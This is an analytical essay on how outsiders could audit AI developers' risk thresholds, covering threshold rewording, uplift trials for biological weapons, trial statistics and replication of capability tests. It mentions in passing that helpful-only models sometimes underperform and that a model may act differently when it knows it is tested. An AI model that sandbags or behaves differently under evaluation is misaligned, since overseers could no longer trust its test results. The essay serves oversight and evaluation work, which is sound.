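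The hardest item to obtain is a dated forecast of what would happen without safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports must analyze the risk that remains after its mitigations, which is again *p*(1 − *s*), where *p* is the risk without safeguards and *s* is the share of it they remove. The company must also discuss how effective its mitigations are, so an auditor might be able to infer *p*. The developer would do better to record *p* and *s* separately on the day of the trigger.

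Nobody can check *p* from outcomes while the safeguards are on, so the forecast should also include related predictions that someone can check. Suppose a developer forecasts a 5% yearly chance of serious harm from the model without safeguards. It also predicts that its filters will stop about 200 serious attempts a month, and that outside testers working without the filters will complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task six times in ten. If the filters stop three attempts a month and the testers fail every time, the 5% was probably too high, and the developer can't credibly claim that it expected these results, because its predictions are on record.

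A company may not want to publish such a forecast, since it could show attackers where to look. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the company later hands over the document, the auditor can confirm that the text is the original by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published one. The company could still deposit hashes of several contradictory forecasts and reveal only the best forecast, so an outsider should count the deposits.

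The developer should also list the alternatives it considered, with rough costs. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify the risks, but not to record the options it rejected. Without a list, a company can later present its choice as the only one available, and a critic can propose an alternative that was not feasible at the time.

A preserved copy of the model lets later testers check the original scores. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The weights alone are not enough to reconstruct what users could do, which also depended on the filters, hidden instructions and connected tools, all of which change often. Testers in 2027 will also have better techniques than testers in 2025 and may draw out abilities that nobody could have found earlier. Such a result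 would show that the model was dangerous, but not that the developer was careless. To judge whether the developer could have found those abilities, the auditor also needs the old test setup and should run both the old and new tests.

### How moving a threshold defeats an audit

If ten models cross a threshold, and in four cases the developer thinks the crossing is harmless and rewrites the threshold before deciding, the record will contain only the six triggers that the developer considered genuine. An auditor looking for false alarms may find none, although the developer itself thought the original threshold had produced four in ten. If the developer was wrong about one of those four, the record also omits a miss.

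In practice it can be hard to tell whether a threshold has moved. Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered AI systems that could "significantly help" threat actors make and use them. The wording is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Since version 3.3, the system must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Other parts of the definition changed at the same time:

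| Part of the definition | Before May 26, 2026 | Since then | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the model must give | Significant help | Replacing a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Harder to cross |
| Size of the possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| Team using the model | For example, moderately resourced and backed by experts | Well-resourced, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
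| Comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the AI models of 2023 | Easier to audit |

On its policy page, Anthropic called the new wording a revision that would better track the threat it was concerned about. But in the system card for Opus 4.8, the first it published under the new wording, it called the change a clarification of what it had meant. It added that its past arguments for why a model fell short of the old threshold would also work for the new one. This assurance covers only models that Anthropic had already cleared. A model could clearly meet the old threshold but fall short of the new one, by giving a team of experts a great deal of help without replacing any of them.

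In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the change, saying that the new threshold is strictly harder to pass and that "clarification" is a poor description of it. He doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that matters, and suspects that a well-funded state could manage with second-tier ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the change as a revision that raises the bar. Both are right that the new threshold requires more help from a model, but it is not strictly harder to pass, because the new wording covers less extreme weapons. A model could therefore cross the new threshold without having crossed the old one.

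The change in wording may have made no difference for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had cleared Mythos Preview under the old wording and considered Opus 4.8 weaker overall, which suggests that it would have cleared Opus 4.8 too. *Construct validity* points out that this inference requires Opus 4.8 to be no more capable in any relevant respect, while Anthropic's own results put it ahead on parts of two tests. The simplest remedy would have been to judge Opus 4.8 under both wordings and publish both answers. Mowshowitz did not think the model had crossed only the old threshold, but wanted Anthropic to say so if it had.

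Developers sometimes have good reasons to relax a threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, notes that the company had always kept the ability to revise its policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz concedes that companies could not risk writing strict rules if they could never loosen them, but he wants a much higher bar for changes that respond to a pending event. An auditor can apply this higher bar by treating any rewording in the months around a trigger or a near miss as a separate decision with its own file.

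OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their thresholds too. Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, a model could count as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel biological threat. In the 2025 version, High covers help for novices with known threats, and help for experts counts only at the Critical level, where the new threat must be highly dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a separate level for models that help experts develop novel biological threats. In February 2025 the company dropped it in favor of a single level concerned with poorly resourced actors. The cyber threshold in that update required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By September, Google DeepMind had replaced this with its wording about additional expected harm. An auditor comparing the company's cyber decisions from spring and autumn 2025 would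 be comparing decisions made under different thresholds.

### A threshold that contains a counterfactual

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research several times. In the October 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model could meet the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By February 10, 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but wrote that confident judgments were becoming harder and required assessments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level test.

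Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting the policy, mainly that one company can't make the industry safe alone. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so dropping the test didn't end that commitment. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to determine whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, so an auditor can't track the answer from year to year.

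A model can now meet the threshold either by replacing Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost or by speeding up AI progress enough. Under version 3.0, the model had to be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1, from April 2026, instead used as its baseline the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It required double that rate, meaning as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. If the baseline is a ninefold yearly gain from more computing power and better algorithms, double the rate is an 81-fold yearly gain. Version 3.4, from July, added a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much.

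Let *g* be the actual rate of progress, *c* the rate to expect without AI's help, and *h* the fastest earlier rate. Version 3.1 required *g* ≥ 2*c*. Version 3.4 requires

*g* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*).

Both versions also require automation to plausibly account for much of the doubling. The April version required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but since July this must seem likely.

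The two rules differ most when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 units a year, and the rate now would be 7 without AI's help but is 15 with it. This meets the April threshold, since 15 exceeds 14, but not the July one, which requires 20. Anthropic says in its changelog that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue without speeding up.

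Under the July wording, an auditor can rule out a crossing without estimating *c* if *g* is below 2*h*. This helps because *c* can't be observed without rerunning the year without AI tools, and two careful analysts who put it at 7 and 8 would reach opposite verdicts under the April rule. An auditor can estimate *h* from past results, at least after deciding when AI's contribution became significant. Confirming a crossing still requires an estimate of *c*, since more staff or computing power might have sped up progress even without AI.

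The estimates have come close to the threshold. Zinner reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures for the period to July 15, 2026. A baseline 2% lower would have put the estimate above 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read a later METR report as showing that Anthropic had since crossed it. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

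Anthropic made its November 10 declaration in an amended S-1, the document that a US company files before offering shares to the public. It cited its overall rate of progress as well as future models. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. In the November 10 version, it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy pages.

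A company has good reason to act on expectations, because if it waits for benchmark scores to show faster progress, the research behind that progress will already be finished and its response will be late. But in the filing Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also used redactions to keep METR from publishing the forecasts for future models, because it worried that such details could help competitors speed up. Without a date, the expectation can't be proven wrong. Anthropic could have deposited a sealed forecast, such as an 80% chance that progress in the first half of 2027 would exceed twice the historical rate, and an auditor could have opened and scored it later.

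### Who can demand the record

A complete record is of little use to an auditor who has no right to see it. Anthropic gave METR access by invitation. METR worked for about 11 weeks with internal data that the company provided and interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. A company that invites an evaluator decides what the evaluator sees, and can decline to invite it again.

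Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This reviewer can establish that a risk report came out on time and reached the board, but a company could pass the review even if its threshold were far too high.

External reviewers of the risk reports receive the text with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and whatever the company withheld from the public. They can also criticize the threshold itself. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, a problem that a purely procedural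 review would have missed. But Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, in which case nobody outside the company sees how the whole argument fits together.

Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report, though METR reviewed a section of it anyway.

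The November declaration makes the first condition awkward to apply. It concerned future models, so read literally, the next report might cover no highly capable model. Anthropic could then redact it heavily without having to commission a review. But elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists external review among its plans for this threshold. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, which would supply much of what an auditor needs.

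Legislation can create duties that a company can't drop by rewriting its policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it redacts what it publishes, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This protects the wording and the stated reasons from later revision. But the law sets no standard for where a threshold should be, so a developer can comply with the law even if its thresholds are badly set.

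New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Incident reports may reveal a missed threshold crossing, but if a crossing triggers safeguards and they work, there is no incident to report.

Illinois will require more under SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits will assess the threshold itself only if auditors judge the company against something beyond its own framework. Otherwise, the audit will resemble Anthropic's procedural review, except that it will be legally required, and a company will pass if it observed a badly set threshold.

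The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the substance. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must justify the risk tiers they use and estimate when their models will reach the next one. Each year they must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they followed it. They send their frameworks and a report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand further documents and evaluate models itself. It could therefore challenge a threshold as badly set, but it has no duty to return to an old trigger and ask whether the safeguards were necessary. An auditor who wants to do that still needs the developer's agreement, preferably signed before the trigger, when the developer doesn't yet know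 whether the records will be embarrassing.

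## Testing the model with its safeguards off

Once a developer has added safeguards to a model, nobody can observe what the public would have done without them. But the developer can still let a few vetted people use the unprotected model in a controlled setting while keeping the safeguards on for everyone else. If these people do much better at a stand-in for the dangerous task than similar people without the model, the model provides uplift, whether or not anyone outside has tried to misuse it.

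The risk from a model without safeguards depends on the number of attempts to misuse it as well as on uplift. Suppose that 20 people a year try to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with ordinary resources. A model that multiplies this chance by 2.5 adds a yearly risk of about 3%. If only two people try, it adds about 0.3%. The $50 million safeguards from the earlier example are worth their cost above a risk of about 0.56%, so the same laboratory result would justify a trigger in the first case and suggest a false alarm in the second. The laboratory result doesn't include the number of attempts, so an auditor has to get it from another source.

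### Preparing the model

Testers switch off the filters and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise a low score might mean only that the model declined to help. Removing refusals doesn't always work. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company doesn't think this affected its conclusions. On one virology test of Claude Opus 4, the finished model did better than the helpful-only variants. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore ran its automated tests on several snapshots from training and reported the highest score.

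Trials with people take too long for this, so participants usually work with one early snapshot. The developer then uses automated tests to check that the snapshot is about as capable as the released model. The auditor should ask to see this check. Anthropic's trial of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, used a snapshot that was probably weaker than the final model.

Testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model. They give it search tools and specialist software, let it reason at length, and revise their prompts after studying its failures. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos 5 system card that faulty tool calls had slightly affected its earlier scores for Opus 4.8.

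The computing budget matters too. Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens for a biological design task, while human participants could spend two to three hours on it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends showing how the score changes with a larger budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found the model's limit. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it.

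### Trials with written plans

In most uplift trials, people write a plan or answer questions, and experts grade their work. Early trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists three from 2024. The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a 2023 chatbot and found no significant difference. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts.

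The results had changed by May 2025. The Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53. All participants made critical errors.

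Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and expected significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4 was below the lower cutoff, but in May 2025 Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was reasonable. The system card gives a spread of 13 percentage points for both groups. If this is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so the trial could not establish that the true figure was below 2.8. Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign that a model needed ASL-3. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 needed to meet the threshold.

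The upper cutoff was badly chosen because no model could have reached it. Since the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups' scores, it was also impossible to meet, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. A developer that expresses a cutoff as a ratio should first run a small control group to check that a model could reach it.

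Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial of this kind. Amazon has since run a much larger one, which Gupta and colleagues describe. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had 527 participants, most with some college-level training in a relevant science. One group wrote plans without the model and later revised them with its help. A second group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. People without the model could use a traditional search engine. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had contributed.

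Amazon's team set its main decision rule in advance. It would count uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality improved by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This had to hold for both new and revised plans. Only the results for radiological weapons met the rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

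Amazon's decision rule is lenient. A model that helped people greatly with writing a plan but not at all with revising one would pass. So would a model with an effect too small for the trial to detect. For each type of weapon, roughly 90 people worked without the model and 45 had it from the start. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.7 after correcting for, say, 20 comparisons. A more cautious rule would clear the model only if the whole confidence interval lay below the cutoff. The second test has the same weakness. An auditor should compare the protected and unprotected versions directly to find out how much the safeguards reduced the uplift.

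As models improved, Anthropic began testing them with better-trained people. For Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for a demanding virology procedure within 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. Both groups had ten people, and the earlier one could spread the work over four days instead of three, so the difference of one error may have had little to do with the models.

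Some tests measure whether a model can replace a specialist, which matters for Anthropic's higher weapons threshold. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had six teams design ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had erased the specialists' advantage. When it repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialist teams did slightly better. With so few teams, either result could easily be due to chance. All the teams also had the model, whereas a direct test would compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't.

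### Trials in the laboratory

Uplift can be very large on written and computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

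Hands-on trials have found much less evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, partly because everyone did well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot using OpenAI's o1 model, which was too small to yield significant results.

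*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization Active Site, reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

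Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The assisted group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the later tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that assistance made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

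The models may have helped so much more on paper than in the lab for several reasons. Novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the cloning task, which requires choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. The assisted group asked for materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Some participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, the only task where the researchers checked this.

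Differences in scoring also explain part of the gap. Graders of written plans give partial credit, while the main result of the laboratory trial counted only people who finished. If Anthropic had counted only plans without critical errors, every group in its 2025 trial would have scored 0%, with no measurable uplift. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, they found a probable benefit in every task they analyzed this way. An auditor comparing two trials should therefore first put their results on the same kind of scale.

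### How many people a trial needs

When few people succeed, a trial needs many participants to detect even a large relative effect. Let *a* be the success rate without the model and *b* the rate with it. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% success rate requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

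| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 25% | about 45 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Hong and colleagues planned for about 150 participants because they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the assisted group to finish the core tasks. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

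A trial with ten people per group could hardly detect such an effect. If nobody in the control group succeeded, at least five of the ten assisted people would have to succeed for the difference to be significant. If the true success rate for assisted people were 10%, this would happen in fewer than one in 500 trials. A developer that ran such a trial and reported "no significant uplift" would have learned almost nothing about whether its model had crossed a threshold.

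Small trials work better with graded scores. A trial with nine people per group and the same spread of scores as Anthropic's 2025 trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 percentage points. The observed difference for Opus 4 was 38 points. In laboratory work, developers can also record intermediate steps, which more people complete than the whole task.

The auditor should check the confidence interval of any null result. In the laboratory trial, the assisted group was 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With an interval this wide, the models may have made novices much less likely to finish, or more than twice as likely.

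This result bears on the May 2025 trigger because Opus 4 was among the models that participants could use. It is a reason to lower one's estimate of how much Opus 4 could help a novice in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary. The upper end of the interval is slightly below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable, but Anthropic's cutoff referred to total uplift, while the trial covered only laboratory work, with equipment and materials provided. Uplift at separate stages multiplies, so a model that made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three stages would make it about 2.7 times as likely overall. Anthropic also couldn't have used the result in May, since the trial began in late June.

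### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Many people find the weak laboratory results reassuring because they share this assumption. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also held dialogues with three models from 2024, which gave accurate guidance for a virology procedure, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to biological weapons.

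The dialogues are good evidence that models can describe many of the steps. They don't test whether a novice could carry out those steps, and making explosives is different from working with living cells. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion therefore goes further than their evidence.

The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Cell culture was supposed to be hard for beginners because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group managed it. This fits Anthropic's 2024 pilot, in which people without a model also did well. But very few participants completed all the core tasks. In cloning, at least some of the difficulty came from wrong information supplied by the models. That problem has little to do with manual skill, and better models may correct it.

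*ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. One OpenAI model also wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA, which reduces the need for manual skill. These results suggest that a trial of mid-2025 models is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

### Choosing the comparison group

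Uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, shows that the Forum's members had chosen different baselines by May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with online resources from 2023 and OpenAI with tools from 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. All of them required the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or similar, and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what such words mean.

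Suppose each new generation of models makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the one before. A developer that compares each model with its public predecessor will always measure an uplift of 1.4 and never reach a cutoff of 2.8. If the developer compared each model with the original baseline instead, it would first exceed the cutoff at the fourth generation, with an uplift of about 3.8.

An auditor still needs the current baseline to estimate how much harm a particular model's safeguards prevent. A good trial would therefore have three groups: one with resources from a fixed year, one with the best alternatives available on the day of the trigger, and one with the unprotected model.

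Recreating the internet of an earlier year is difficult. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI-generated summaries that search engines now show, and four people in their control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. A control group without any AI is also not quite the same as a 2023 baseline, because chatbots already existed in 2023. The trials by RAND and OpenAI suggest that those chatbots added little to written plans, so the two baselines probably give similar results for such plans.

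### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows that a model is safe. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but later clearly exceeded them. On one virology test, experts average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them before Opus 4 came out, and Mythos 5.1 scores 58%. Anthropic therefore couldn't have learned from a pass on this test whether Opus 4 differed from its predecessor in any way that mattered.

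Small differences near the top of a scale may reflect style. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, while the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which skipped minor steps that earn points under the rubric.

An auditor who wants to compare models across several years needs some tests that stay the same, but developers understandably drop tests that have stopped being useful. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview omits the tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. Anthropic also plans to retire a biological design test it had used for Opus 4, because the automatic scoring can reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't work. Old automated tests take little effort to run, so developers could keep a few of them and report the results separately.

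As automated tests saturate, assessments depend more on expert judgment, and the experts may be few and disagree. Three chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Outside reviewers of this assessment agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the higher weapons threshold, but wanted the company to consult more experts.

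### Volunteers and real attackers

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that can bias a trial in either direction. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and ended the trial after eight weeks. Anthropic's threshold at the time was based on an attacker with funding and up to a year.

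The choice of volunteers also matters. For most types of weapon, Amazon excluded people with no relevant training because it thought they could not act on the model's advice, and people with completed degrees in the field because it thought they could already plan an attack. This selection fits a threshold about novices but gives little evidence of how much a model helps experts. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 helped more when the user had more expertise. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview had the impression that it helped most where the user knew least, though one suspected that people might be missing errors outside their own field.

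Amazon also tried to relate its volunteers' plans to real attacks. Experts estimated each plan's chance of success, and the team compared the averages with the share of past plots that had led to the use of an agent. In the database it used, that share was 23 of 89 for biological plots and 3 of 42 for radiological ones, so it set cutoffs of 26% and 7%. The model-assisted radiological plans averaged 23%, well above their own cutoff but below the biological one. A cutoff set this way is lowest where past attackers were least successful. It also doesn't account for how well people would have done without the model, so exceeding it doesn't demonstrate uplift.

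Auditors should ask for the best individual results as well as the average. A catastrophe requires only one success, and a model that enabled one volunteer in a hundred to succeed would barely change the group's average score. In the virology protocol trial, people using Mythos Preview made fewer fatal errors on average than people using Opus 4.6, but the best protocol from each group contained two fatal errors.

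## Having outsiders repeat the assessment

Developers ran many of the tests described above on their own models. They chose the volunteers, the model snapshot and how hard to try, and they knew the consequences they would face if the model scored high. In a replication, another team repeats the assessment on the same model or a preserved copy. This can correct a wrong estimate of what the model could do and sometimes reveal a threshold crossing that everyone missed.

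### Reruns, fresh tests and later retests

The simplest replication is a rerun, in which another team gives the same model the same test. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, one of the teams probably had a faulty tool, a smaller budget or a more lenient grader. If the scores agree, the result is reproducible, but the test may still be a poor measure of danger. Outsiders can rerun a test only if they have access to it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides an open collection of cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Any team can run it, but later models may have been trained on its solutions.

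Testing the same capability with a different test shows whether the first result depended on quirks of the original. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on the security company's own challenges, some of which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top tier, called Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not mean much for weaker models.

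In a later retest, outsiders test a preserved copy of an old model with better elicitation methods than anyone had when the developer made its decision. Only this kind of replication can show that a model had passed a threshold before anyone noticed. The old weights haven't changed, so any ability the retest brings out was already there when the developer saved them. Outsiders who test the model at the time of the decision are limited to the methods of that time. If nobody yet knows the technique that would bring out a dangerous ability, every team will agree that the model falls short of the threshold, and if one team does find the ability, the crossing has not gone unnoticed. Testing a newer model later can't show what the old one could do, because the newer model may have gained the ability in the meantime.

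The one exception is when the new method supplies the ability itself, for instance if testers connect the old model to a search tool that contains the answers, or let a newer model write its plans. Testers can check for this by giving the same help to a model that everyone agrees was too weak to pass the threshold. Say the threshold is a score of 50%, and a model scored 30% in May 2025. In 2027, the preserved copy scores 31% with the original setup, which suggests it is intact, and 62% with the new methods. If a weak model from 2024 scores 12% with the new methods, the 2025 model had probably passed the threshold. If the weak model scores 58%, the new tools account for most of the 2025 model's score.

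Retesting several snapshots can also show when a model crossed the threshold. Suppose the January snapshot scores below the threshold on a retest and the March snapshot scores above it. If the developer declared the threshold crossed in September, the declaration came six to eight months late.

A retest can sometimes reveal more capability just by using a larger token budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the 32-step network attack described earlier. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Performance kept improving as the budget rose to 100 million tokens, and using the larger budgets took no particular skill. A developer that tested with a small budget might therefore have missed that its model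 had crossed a threshold. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run cost AISI only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights.

### Settling the rules before testing

Outsiders who know the developer's verdict may keep testing when their own result contradicts it and stop when it agrees. An auditor can reduce this bias by giving each team several unlabeled snapshots with the filters off, including one model clearly below the threshold and one clearly above it. Testers may still identify a model if it outputs its own name or they recognize its style, so the auditor should ask each team at the end to guess which snapshot caused the trigger. If most testers guess correctly, the results deserve less trust.

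Each team should also log its elicitation effort, including tokens, hours of expert work, tools and the number of attempts, so that the auditor can trace a disagreement to its cause.

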